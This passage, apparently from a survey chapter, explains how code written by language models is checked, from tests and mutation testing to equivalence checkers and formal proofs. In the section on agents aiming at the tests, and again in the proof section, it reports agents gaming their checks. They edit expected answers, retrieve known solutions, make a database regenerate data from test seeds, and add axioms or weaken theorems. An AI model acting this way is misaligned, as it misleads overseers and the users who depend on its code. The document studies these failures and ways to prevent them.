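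For security flaws, the usual test is even weaker. A bug report often includes an attack input that crashes the program, and the simplest way to check a patch is to run that input again. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. Its compiler should pack long lists of arguments into an array, but because of a wrong number in one condition, it sometimes didn't. Another part of the program then treated an ordinary value as an array and crashed. An agent added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped the attack input from crashing the program, but similar code elsewhere still read the wrong memory. And if the first argument was an array, the program used it as the whole list of arguments and gave a wrong answer without reporting an error.

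PatchBench contains 213 such flaws in C and C++ programs. It tests each patch against further attack inputs produced by a fuzzer, compares the patched program with a correctly repaired version on harmless inputs (differential testing), and runs the project's own tests. The three best agents stopped the original attack input in over 97% of cases. Their success rates fell to between 75% and 82% with the additional attack inputs, and to about half with all the checks. There were 67 tasks that none of the 11 agents solved.

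Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose correct fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary flaws. But the agents do seem more likely to change code where the program crashes. On an older benchmark, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function listed in the crash report in 64% of the cases where the developers had fixed the flaw elsewhere.

### Correct patches that fail

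Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a February 2026 audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.

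For example, one problem asked for type hint support in a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so any solution that uses a different name fails immediately. In a SymPy problem, the developers fixed three bugs at once, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

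The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were hard for o3, but it amounts to 82 problems. Even if the 362 problems outside that group had no faults, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty, more than the 5% to 10% estimated by the research group Epoch AI. In another audit, OpenAI explained that tests written for a pull request (a proposed change to a project) often check for that specific change instead of accepting any valid solution.

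A model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the published fix. The tests for one Django problem require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because the scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

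A new bug usually has no finished tests, so a coding agent has to write its own. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how good such tests are. Agents wrote tests for 619 problems in ten programming languages, and the researchers ran the tests on 82,579 patches, about two-thirds of which were wrong. The last column of the table gives the share of problems where an agent's tests reproduced the bug and classified every patch correctly.

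| Model writing the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Problems with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

The tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the most wrong patches in the table but accepted only half of the correct ones. If half of an agent's patches are correct, the formula for accepted programs implies that about 81% of the patches that pass these tests are correct, against about 75% for Claude Opus 4.8's tests. The stricter tests are therefore better only if the agent can easily produce more patches. The last column is a harsh measure because one mistake among a problem's patches, which average about 130, is enough to fail.

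Lu and colleagues count a patch as correct if it passes the official tests, which can be wrong. They removed problems whose official tests looked weak or too specific, but some doubtful cases remain. One problem concerns a web server that should accept several network addresses in a setting. The official tests check the order of the addresses. The tests by GPT-5.6 Sol ignore the order but require an error when the setting is empty, which the official tests don't require. The problem description doesn't specify either behavior, so the model's tests aren't clearly worse. Lu and colleagues also left out problems whose bugs nearly every agent could reproduce, so the scores would probably be higher on ordinary bugs.

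### What maintainers would merge

A patch that behaves correctly may still not be good enough to use, because maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other parts alone. According to The Decoder, the research organisation METR (2026) had four maintainers of three projects review 296 patches that AI had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

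The reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to fix the main problem, according to the developer news site daily.dev. The patches came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, which had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments as a human developer would. METR therefore doesn't regard the result as a fundamental limit on the agents' ability. The result also can't be compared directly with the 19.8% from Yu and colleagues, who used different patches, but the gap suggests that many rejections had little to do with whether the program gave the right output.

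FrontierCode 2.0 is meant to apply these standards in its grading. Maintainers of open-source projects each spent more than 40 hours per task developing realistic problems and criteria for judging solutions. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. Five other models scored between 17.7% and 26.3%. Because solutions can earn partial credit, these scores are not the share of solutions that a maintainer would merge.

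Many of the new criteria concern requirements that a careful developer would infer. For example, if a user reports a bug in one function and a similar function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. A test of the reported case would pass even if the agent fixed only the first function.

Maintainers also make mistakes. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, and Cognition reports that it often found subtle errors in the merged code during its reviews. In one case, an agent found a security flaw in the merged code.

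### When the writer of the program aims at the tests

Most of the wrong patches so far seem to be honest mistakes, but an agent that can see the tests can also pass them on purpose without solving the problem. For example, it can pass the test for [5, 3, 7] with a function that always returns 7. An agent that can change the test files can even replace the expected answer with its program's output. When an agent chooses its program to fit the tests, the rate at which they accept ordinary wrong programs no longer applies.

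*EvilGenie* (2025) describes an experiment that made both kinds of cheating easy. Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, sometimes cheated openly, and Google's Gemini CLI also misbehaved.

An agent can also cheat by looking up the answer. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had a model read records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to find those where the agent had retrieved the known solution. In the same study, the score of another model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor recommends restricting what agents can access during a test.

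*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a system in which agents write a key-value store from scratch and then repeatedly try to make it faster. A *key-value store* is a database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. The main correctness test checks that reading a key returns exactly the bytes last written to that key. In this example, the agent never changed the tests.

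After about 12 rounds without progress, the database became about six times faster. A surprised human reviewer read the code and found a random number generator in the part that handles reads. The test data came from YCSB, a standard benchmark that computes each value from the key and a small number called a seed. The agent exploited this by making the database throw away the values, keep only a 16-byte seed for each key and recompute the value on each read. Every read returned the right bytes, so the database passed.

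One of the paper's example specifications has 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 gigabytes in total, and allows 8 gigabytes of memory. Storing the seeds instead would take only 4 gigabytes. But real data, such as customers' addresses, can't be recomputed from a formula, so the database would lose it.

Krentsel and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later traced the failure to both the requirements and the test data. The requirements never stated that the database had to store the values it received, which had seemed too obvious to write down. The test data was unrealistically predictable, so more tests with the same kind of data would not have helped.

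In another run, the agent noticed that the keys in the test data were whole numbers with hardly any gaps. It used each key directly as a position in memory, which is faster than the usual method but would fail for most real keys, such as names. This optimisation is legitimate if a user's keys do have this form, so Liu and colleagues recommend stating such facts in the specification when they are true and scrambling the test keys when they are not.

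### Making tests harder to fool

An agent can't edit the tests if they are run from a copy it can't change, and it can't copy the answers from tests that are hidden from it. In *EvilGenie*, hidden tests detected little cheating that a language model couldn't detect by reading the programs. Code that lists the expected answers is easy to recognise. Hidden tests are also less useful if the agent remembers the solution, as with SWE-bench Verified, or can predict the test data, as with the key-value store.

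For the key-value store, Liu and colleagues suggest putting fresh random data into the values on every run, so that no program can recompute them. They also suggest restarting the database and checking that it still has its data. In Jitskit, a separate agent regularly checks the code for signs of cheating and adds tests to catch it. With this agent, Jitskit produced databases that passed every test for all 18 specifications and were faster than four established systems. Claude Code on its own either cheated or produced slower databases. Jitskit's databases may still contain tricks that the agent missed.

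As in the experiment by He and colleagues, separately written tests help with honest mistakes only if they aren't based on the same misunderstanding as the program. Lu and colleagues improved a small model's test writing by training it on examples chosen for how well their tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. The training roughly tripled the share of problems on which the model made no mistakes.

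*Mutation testing* measures how good a set of tests is by inserting small faults into a program and counting how many the tests catch. Each faulty version is a *mutant*. One mutant of the corrected `largest` might return the last number in the list, and another might start with `best = 0`. Both pass the test with [5, 3, 7]. Adding [3, 7, 5] catches the first mutant, and adding [-4, -2] catches the second. Some changes, such as replacing `>` with `>=` in this function, don't affect the result, so someone has to recognise those mutants as harmless.

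Yu and colleagues used this method to strengthen their tests for SWE-bench Verified. The first tests that GPT-5 wrote rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 190 of the 500 problems. Adding tests for lines of code that no test had run raised the number only to 198. Having the model write wrong mutants that passed the existing tests, then add tests to catch them, raised it to 251. The small gain from covering more lines is unsurprising because running a line doesn't check that it does the right thing. For example, the single test with [5, 3, 7] runs every line of the faulty `largest`.

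Yu and colleagues could start from the developers' correct fix. A developer who has just received a new program from a model has only the candidate, but mutation testing can still be useful. Suppose the candidate is the faulty `largest`, and a tool changes `best = 0` to `best = 1`. The mutant still passes the test with [5, 3, 7], so the developer needs a list whose largest number is below 1 to catch it. If the developer chooses [-4, -2] and works out that the answer should be -2, the test will catch both the mutant and the original bug. A test with [0] will catch only the mutant.

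## Exact checks that need no full proof

Testing `largest` on [-4, -2] exposes its bug, but someone has to think of trying negative numbers. Other tools analyze the program's text to check whether a property holds for every possible input, or for every input up to a certain size. The property is usually narrower than full correctness, and the tool may run out of time or report a problem that doesn't exist.

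### Compilers and type checkers

A *type* is a kind of value, such as a number or a piece of text. A type checker, which many compilers include, works out the type of each expression in a program and reports operations applied to the wrong types. In TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with types, the function `parseInt` converts text to a number, so the type checker rejects code that passes it a number. The check usually takes seconds, and the result holds for every input.

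A type checker would accept both the faulty and the corrected `largest`, because both take a list of numbers and return a number. Stricter type systems rule out more errors. Rust's type system prevents many crashes and security flaws by tracking which parts of a program may use each piece of memory. Type checkers also reject some harmless programs, such as one with a type error in a branch that never runs. And some type checkers are not sound. With TypeScript's default settings, reading the eleventh element of an array of ten numbers gives `undefined`, but the type checker treats the result as a number.

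Software can enforce types while the model writes, instead of checking them afterwards. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*. A filter checks each token the model draws and rejects it if no continuation could give the program correct types. The software then draws another. After `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number, the filter rejects `, 10)` because `parseInt` takes text, but allows `.toString()`, which converts the number to text. In their TypeScript experiments, 94% of compile errors were type errors, and the filter cut compile errors by more than half. Slightly more programs also passed their tests, but Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) retested the same six models in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* and found that fewer passed with the filter. Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval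 tasks without it and 72.3% with it. The filter doesn't support all of TypeScript, so it sometimes rejected valid code and pushed the model towards unlikely programs that ran past the time or token limit. When Biagiola and colleagues used a syntax filter that accepted every valid program, filtering improved the results, by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one.

### Static analysers

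Static analysis means examining a program without running it, so type checking is one form of it. Other static analysers keep track of the values that each variable can have. Here is a function for prices that are all above zero:

```python
def average_price(prices):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price
        count += 1
    if total > 0:
        return total / count
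    return 0
```

An analyser that tracks each variable separately finds that `count` is 0 or more, and warns of a possible division by zero. This is a false alarm, because `total` can exceed 0 only if the loop has run at least once, and then `count` is at least 1. An analyser that also tracks how variables are related can avoid it, but needs more time and memory.

A sound analyser warns whenever it can't rule out an error, so if it gives no warnings, the program has no errors of the kind it looks for. To reduce false alarms, many analysers leave out the warnings most likely to be false. These tools still raise some false alarms, and they also miss some real errors, so a program that gets no warnings may still contain the errors they look for.

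### Symbolic execution and bounded model checking

*Symbolic execution* runs a program on symbols instead of particular values. Given a list of two unknown numbers, *a* and *b*, a symbolic execution tool follows both outcomes of every `if` in `largest` and records the conditions that lead to each. On one path, *a* and *b* are both at most 0, and the function returns 0. The tool then uses a *solver*, a program that searches for values meeting a set of logical conditions, to check whether the function can take this path when 0 is not in the list. The solver finds, for example, *a* = −1 and *b* = −1, which exposes the bug even though nobody thought to test negative numbers.

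If the solver shows that no path can violate the specification, the function is correct for every list of two numbers. But each extra element in the list doubles the number of paths through `largest`, so there are 1,024 for ten elements and over a million for twenty. Tools therefore limit the length of the input or stop after a set time. They also need a description of any library function whose code they can't follow.

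*Bounded model checking* replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and turns the whole program into one formula. A solver then looks for an input that violates the specification. The tool doesn't have to list the paths one by one, but every extra copy makes the formula larger, and the solver may time out. A check with 14 copies can't detect an error that first appears on the fifteenth pass through the loop.

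A small experiment suggests that results from a limited range of inputs often hold beyond it. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, ran model-written code for ten tasks on every input in such a range, then used symbolic execution to extend the results. In 2,245 of 2,263 cases, the result held for every input. In seven cases, the code failed on an input outside the range. The remaining eleven results were confirmed only up to a bound, and four of them failed beyond it. The ranges came from the wording of each task, so ranges chosen with less care could miss more failures.

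### The old program as the specification

Symbolic execution and bounded model checking need a specification, which someone usually has to write. If a model rewrites a working program to make it faster or translate it, the old program can serve as the specification. *Equivalence checking* compares the two programs, as differential testing does, but uses a solver to consider all inputs instead of a sample. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed this for compilers in 1998 and called it translation validation.

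Suppose a model tries to speed up a division in C:

```c
int before(int x) { return x / 8; }
int after(int x)  { return x >> 3; }
```

The second function shifts `x` three binary places to the right. Compilers similarly replace `x * 8` with a left shift routinely, as Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*. To compare the division with the shift, a tool represents `x` as 32 binary digits and writes a formula for each digit of both results. It then uses a solver to look for an `x` that makes the results differ. The solver might return `x = −1`, because C's division rounds towards zero and gives 0, while the shift rounds down and gives −1.

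If the tool adds the condition that `x` is not negative, the solver shows that no difference exists. That result covers about 2.1 billion values of `x`. A computer could run both functions on all of them, but two 64-bit inputs have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations, which is too many to run.

The new program doesn't have to behave exactly like the old one, because C leaves the result of some operations undefined. Tools therefore often check *refinement*, which allows the new program more freedom where the old one had no defined result. One such tool is Alive2, which works on the intermediate code of LLVM, a set of compiler components for C, Rust and many other languages. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, give its definition of refinement, which must hold for every input:

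- If the old program immediately does something undefined, such as dividing by zero, the new program may do anything.
- If the old program returns *poison*, a marker for an invalid result such as an overflow, the new program may return any value but must not immediately do anything undefined.
- If the old program returns an ordinary value, the new program must return the same value and must not immediately do anything undefined.

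Alive2 can time out on long programs or wide numbers. It also checks only one number width at a time and unrolls loops only up to a bound. On 30 correct rewrites without loops, it confirmed 20 and timed out on the other 10. Liao and colleagues had a language model write proofs for the rewrites instead, and the proof checker Lean accepted a proof for each one.

### Faster code from a model

Modern processors can apply one instruction to several numbers at once, and *vectorising* a loop means rewriting it to use such instructions. Compilers do this automatically, but only if static analysis shows it is safe. *LLM-Vectorizer* (Taneja, Laird and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop that three compilers left unchanged because each iteration reads an array element that the next iteration overwrites. GPT-4 wrote a version that reads the old values before overwriting them, and it ran 2.1 to 8.1 times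 as fast as the compilers' versions.

GPT-4 tried to vectorise 149 loops, and its versions of 125 gave the same results as the originals on random inputs. Alive2 confirmed 57 of these, found 37 to be wrong and couldn't decide on 31. So 39% of the loops it could decide were wrong despite passing the tests. In one of these, the original loop read from an array only when a condition failed, but the vectorised version always read from it, which could lead to undefined behaviour.

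Taneja and colleagues assumed that the number of loop passes is a multiple of the group size, usually eight, and that the arrays don't overlap in memory. Any of the 57 loops that Alive2 confirmed under these assumptions might still be wrong for an array of ten numbers, which doesn't divide into groups of eight.

A checker can also help to train the model. In *LLM-VeriOpt*, Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model (3 billion parameters) when Alive2 confirmed its optimisations. Weak tests can pass a program that fails on an unusual input, but Alive2 does so only if the failure lies beyond its bounds. The table shows the results on 4,386 functions.

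| Result of the check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed, with changes | 16.4% | 88.3% |
| Confirmed, but identical to the original | 56.8% | 1.5% |
| Wrong | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid code | 21.1% | 3.0% |
| Undecided | 1.5% | 1.5% |

An unchanged program always passes an equivalence check, so the untrained model's 73.2% rate of confirmed programs is misleading. Speed must be measured separately to show whether the changes are useful. After training, the model's code was an estimated 2.30 times as fast as unoptimised code, close to the 2.39 times for LLVM's hand-written rules for the same job. If Alive2 doesn't confirm a change, the system keeps the original code, so a wrong or undecided answer loses only the possible gain in speed.

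The share of undecided cases is probably low because the functions were short and the researchers excluded those on which Alive2 had timed out when checking LLVM's own changes. *Compiler Runtime Co operative Chain of Verification for LLM Based Code Optimization* (2026) describes another way to handle undecided cases, which is to insert checks that run with the program.

Models can also propose general rules for a compiler, such as extending a rule that replaces `x * 8` with a shift to cover multiplication by any power of two. A mistake in such a rule could affect every program the compiler translates. Liao and colleagues used Alive2 to check the proposed rules and a cost model to confirm that they saved time. They generalised 90 of 102 optimisations.

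### Translating C into Rust

Equivalence checkers can raise many false alarms when the two programs are in different languages. In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) had GPT-6 Sol translate 519 C programs into Rust and ran three tools on every translation. VERT runs property-based testing for two minutes, then bounded model checking for another two, with up to 14 passes through each loop. RustAssure uses symbolic execution for up to three hours per function. The paper's own tool, R2C2, has an AI agent write a proof of refinement that covers runs of any length, and the proof checker Rocq then checks the proof.

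| Tool | Confirmed | Reported a difference | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |
| R2C2 | 486 | 26 | 7 |

R2C2's proofs make it possible to count the other tools' false alarms. VERT reported a difference in 120 translations that R2C2 proved correct. In 65 of these, VERT used inputs that the program doesn't allow, such as an array of the wrong length. In 32, it required identical results where refinement was enough, and in 23, its own preparation of the code changed what the program did. RustAssure reported a difference in 68 of the proved translations.

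Almost all the translations were correct, so most rejections were bound to be mistakes. VERT confirmed only 31% of the translations that R2C2 proved, so a user would often discard good code or have to check it by hand. Neither VERT nor RustAssure accepted any of the three translations that Kim and colleagues found to be wrong, but three cases are too few to estimate how often the tools would accept a wrong translation.

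One of the three errors appears only on strings with billions of characters. The C program stores the length in a 32-bit number, so it treats a string of 2³² + 3 characters as having length 3 and copies only three characters. The Rust version goes through the whole string and crashes. The other two translations crash when the computer runs out of memory, whereas the C version gets a null pointer. Kim and colleagues note that some users would accept this difference.

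The other 23 differences R2C2 reported were false alarms. They arose because R2C2 compares the compiled programs, and the C compiler had already given a definite result to operations that C leaves undefined, mostly overflows. The proofs are also slow and expensive. Each program took an average of 23 minutes and cost $2.91, although the C programs averaged only 13 lines. For an image compression library with 312 lines of C, checking took 12.6 hours for the reading function and 7.0 hours for the writing function.

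### Checking a script against a readable query

Most new programs have no older version to serve as a specification. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a system for checking scripts in Ansible, a language for setting up and managing computers. Astrogator uses specifications that users can read, written in a *formal query language* that resembles English but has an exact meaning. For example, the request to move a file becomes `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`. The user confirms that the query matches the request. Users don't need to know technical details such as the name of a software package on each operating system, because Astrogator looks these up in a hand-written collection of facts.

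Astrogator then runs the script symbolically on a computer whose files, users and settings are unknown. If the script checks whether a file exists, Astrogator follows both possibilities. The result is a list of possible starting conditions, each with the changes the script would make. Astrogator produces a similar list for the query and checks that the script makes all the required changes under compatible conditions. The script may also make other changes or rely on other assumptions, which Astrogator can report to the user. This method works well for Ansible partly because its loops are simple.

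Councilman and colleagues had GPT-4 and five small open models write 1,260 scripts for 21 tasks. They ran the scripts on test computers and found that 334 were correct. The checker Astrogator accepted 277 of the correct scripts (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 wrong ones (92%). Correct scripts made up 26.5% of all scripts and 79.8% of those it accepted. But 643 of the wrong scripts were invalid or didn't run successfully, so a trial run on a spare computer would have caught most of the errors.

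After a false rejection, the user usually has to try again. Many false rejections happened because the collection of facts allowed only one right answer. For example, Astrogator rejected correct scripts that set a variable with `LC_ALL="C"` because it expected `LC_ALL=C`. On three tasks, it rejected every correct script, so a user who kept asking for new scripts might never get one that passed.

About one in five accepted scripts was wrong, and running one could change a computer in unintended ways. One task caused 49 of the 70 false acceptances. The scripts were supposed to copy a file from one place to another on the remote computer, but they copied it from the computer running Ansible instead. Astrogator accepted them because the result would be right if both computers had the same file. Without this task, 93% of the accepted scripts would have been correct.

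In total, 61 of the false acceptances depended on extra assumptions like this one. The experiment ignored these assumptions, but a user who read Astrogator's list of them could have rejected the scripts. Another seven made unwanted changes, such as restarting a computer that didn't need it. The query required a restart if one was necessary but didn't forbid one otherwise.

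## Writing a proof along with the program

Bounded model checking can show that `largest` is correct for every list of up to ten numbers, but not for lists of every length. A proof can cover every length because its argument about a single pass through the loop applies no matter how many passes there are. Writing such a proof used to require an expert, but language models have recently become much better at it.

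### A proof of `largest`

A *precondition* is what must hold of the inputs before a program runs, and a *postcondition* is what must hold of the result afterwards. For `largest`, the precondition is that the list isn't empty, and the postconditions are the two conditions of its specification. Here is the function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, where `requires` marks a precondition and `ensures` a postcondition:

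```dafny
method Largest(numbers: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |numbers| > 0
  ensures best in numbers
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |numbers| ==> numbers[k] <= best
{
  best := numbers[0];
  var i := 0;
  while i < |numbers|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |numbers|
    invariant best in numbers
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> numbers[k] <= best
  {
    if numbers[i] > best { best := numbers[i]; }
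    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

`|numbers|` is the length of the list, and `i` is the number of entries the loop has examined. The second `ensures` line means that no entry exceeds `best`.

A *loop invariant* is a statement that holds before the loop starts and again after every pass. This loop has three: `i` stays between 0 and the length of the list, `best` is in the list, and no entry examined so far exceeds `best`. The proof has three steps.

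1. Before the loop, `best` is the first entry, so it is in the list. The loop hasn't examined any entries yet, so none of them can exceed `best`.
2. Suppose the invariants hold and the loop examines one more entry. If that entry is larger than `best`, it becomes the new `best`. It is in the list, and all the earlier entries are smaller than it. If it isn't larger, `best` stays the same and the new entry doesn't exceed it. The invariants hold again in both cases.
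3. When the loop ends, it has examined every entry, so the last two invariants now give the two postconditions.

Step 2 covers every pass through the loop, so the result holds for lists of any length. Dafny also checks that the loop ends, which is true because `i` rises by one on each pass and stops at the length of the list.

If `best` starts at 0, step 1 fails because 0 may not be in the list. The weaker invariant "`best` is 0 or is in the list" holds throughout, but it doesn't imply the postcondition, because it allows the result to be 0 even when 0 is not in the list. No other invariant will work either, because the function is wrong.

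Dafny also rejects the correct function if its author leaves out an invariant. When Dafny checks the code after a loop, it relies on the invariants for facts about the values that the loop changed. Without the invariant `best in numbers`, it can't prove the first postcondition. This is a false rejection, and adding the missing invariant fixes it without changing the code.

### Automatic solvers and proof assistants

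Dafny turns the program and its annotations into logical formulas, called *proof obligations*, which together imply that the program meets its specification. It does this through an intermediate language called Boogie, then passes the obligations to Z3, an automatic solver (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, 2026). Verus works similarly for Rust. The program's author writes the conditions and invariants, and the solver works out the steps between them. `Largest` needs no proof text beyond its annotations.

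Lean and Rocq are *proof assistants*, in which the author also writes the steps of the proof. The steps are usually commands called *tactics*, which do things like split a claim into cases or use induction on a list. The tactics build a detailed formal proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-line Lean version of the largest-number function, with a proof of about 20 lines.

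In a proof assistant, a faulty tactic can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks the proof that the tactic built. Dafny's users have to trust the solver and the code that translates programs into formulas, which are both much larger than a kernel. A solver may also run out of time without indicating what went wrong, while a proof assistant displays the *proof state*, a list of what remains to be proved and the facts available for proving it.

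### Why a model can guess at a proof

A model can guess at a proof because the checker rejects bad ones, so a wrong guess wastes only the compute used to make and check it. As with any sound checker, *f* is 0, so an accepted program meets its specification no matter how many attempts failed before it.

This works only if the model has to prove the theorem it was given. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, or declare any statement an axiom, and an agent can use either to "prove" something false. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, therefore rejected any submission that contained `sorry`, a new axiom or one of several other known tricks. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026; a different Yao) observed in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* that agents sometimes closed hard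 problems by adding an axiom or by weakening or rewriting the theorem.

### The verify-repair loop

A model rarely has to start again after the checker rejects its work. In a *verify-repair loop*, the model receives the checker's error report, revises the program or the proof, and submits it again. For example, if a model writes `Largest` with `best := 0`, Dafny reports that the invariant `best in numbers` may not hold when the loop begins. The model can then change the starting value to `numbers[0]`, and the next check succeeds.

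A failed proof can mean that the program is wrong, the proof is incomplete or the specification is wrong, so it is hard to decide what to change. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, 2026) describes a loop for Rocq in which an agent usually tries to repair the proof first. After a set number of failures, the agent compares the theorem, the program and the data types with the original request, and rewrites whichever doesn't match.

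Danial and Khan (2026) followed such a loop closely in *TrustedCode*. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, translated ten short Python functions into the language of Why3, another solver-based verifier, with up to ten attempts at each. Functions with only `if` statements took 1.5 attempts on average, those with `for` loops took 4, and those with `while` loops took 5.5. The model never proved a bubble sort. About half of its errors were mistakes about Why3's libraries. Summing an array took all ten attempts. The version that passed used a recursive function instead of the loop, so the proof covers that function and not the original Python code.

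Yao's thesis tested a better loop on 423 Lean tasks from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). Each task gave the model a formal specification, and the model had to write a program and a proof that the program met it. In the benchmark's original loop, the model saw only its last failed attempt and the error log, and could not look anything up. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks in five attempts. Yao then let it reason, keep the whole history of its attempts and search mathlib, Lean's large library of proved mathematics. It solved 60.3% of the tasks with ten calls to the model per task, and 95.0% with 50 calls.

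Yao made the three changes together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The number of calls clearly mattered, since GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers after 20 calls and 42 after 30. Yao suggests this may be because a model tends to stick with its first strategy for many turns before trying a better one. More calls helped the weaker GPT-5.4-mini less. After 50 calls, it had solved 57.0% of the full set but only 17.7% of the large-number tasks.

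### Searching over partial programs

If a model tends to stick with a bad start, one remedy is to keep several partial programs and choose which to extend. *VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) does this by combining a language model and a verifier with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each point in the tree is a partial program, and each branch adds more code. The search repeats four steps.

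1. It selects a partial program to extend.
2. The model adds code until there is enough for the verifier to judge.
3. If the verifier finds an error, the search discards the new code and records a score of −1. If the code passes so far, the search adds it to the tree with a score of +1.
4. The search passes the score back to all the earlier partial programs on that branch.

To select a partial program, the search moves down the tree from the start, always choosing the branch with the highest value of

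*v* + *w* × *c* × √(log *N* / *n*).

Here *v* is the branch's average score so far, *n* is the number of times the search has visited it, and *N* is the number of visits to the point just before it. The second term is larger for rarely visited branches, and the constant *c* sets how much that term counts. Every point also has an option to ask the model for a different continuation. This option has a weight *w* below 1, while ordinary branches have a weight of 1, so the search favors continuing existing code but can always try something new.

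For `Largest`, a branch with `best := 0` would end as soon as Dafny could check the invariant that `best` is in the list. The search would then go back to an earlier point without generating the rest of the program. But a score of +1 can be too high, because code with no errors so far may still have no correct continuation.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the method on nine problems in Dafny and six in Coq, as Rocq was then called, using a CodeLlama model with 34 billion parameters. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the average success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than when the model repeatedly wrote whole programs, an approach that never succeeded in Coq. Showing the model its errors and letting it try again did worst. The researchers suggest that the model may have been bad at using error messages in such rare languages.

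Newer models are much better at this, and search now helps less. Yao built a version for GPT-5.4 in which one agent sent out others with different strategies and could continue from their partial proofs. It solved 67.8% of the 423 tasks within 50 calls, compared with 95.0% for the single agent with an ordinary loop. A second design kept each agent's full history as well as its partial proof. It solved more tasks of medium difficulty with fewer tokens, but the single agent still did better on the hardest tasks, where long uninterrupted work seemed to matter most.

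### Planning the program and proof together

The way a program is written affects how hard it is to prove correct. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of the largest-number function in Lean. The first version sets aside the first entry, calls itself to find the largest of the rest, and compares the two. Its proof follows the same cases as the code, and the statement to prove by induction is the specification itself.

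The second goes through the list with a running maximum, like the Python code. The specification doesn't mention a running maximum, so the proof needs an extra lemma. The lemma is that, for any starting value, the result is either that value or an entry in the list, and is at least as large as the starting value and every entry. If the starting value is the first entry, the lemma implies the specification. If it is 0, the lemma gives only "0 or an entry in the list", the same weak conclusion as before.

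If a model writes the program first, the need for a particular lemma in the proof may become apparent only later. The P³ system starts by drafting several plans that cover both the program and the proof. Each plan states how the program will divide up the problem, which library functions and known theorems it will use, and which invariants and lemmas the proof will need. The agent chooses the plan whose program seems easiest to prove correct, and only then writes the code and proof. It repairs small errors in place, but returns to planning if the proof needs an invariant or major lemma that the plan didn't include.

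Li and colleagues compared P³ with an agent that had only the Lean tools and with one told to write the program before the proof. They used four models and three sets of tasks, with limits of $30 and three hours per task. P³ solved the most tasks in all 12 combinations of model and task set, beating the better of the other two agents by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points. With Claude Opus 4.7, P³ was also 3.3 to 8.3 points ahead of an agent that planned the code but not the proof.

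They ran each combination once, so some of the individual differences could be luck. For example, the 4.6-point lead with Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks drawn from 108 real software libraries amounts to five libraries. P³'s lead in all 12 combinations is stronger evidence. But it solved at most 22.2% of the library tasks, which require several functions to work together.

### Three tasks behind similar scores

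A high score for "verified code" can refer to any of three tasks:

- *Proving given code.* The model receives a program and its specification and writes only the proof.
- *Writing code and proof.* The model receives a specification and writes a program that meets it, along with the proof.
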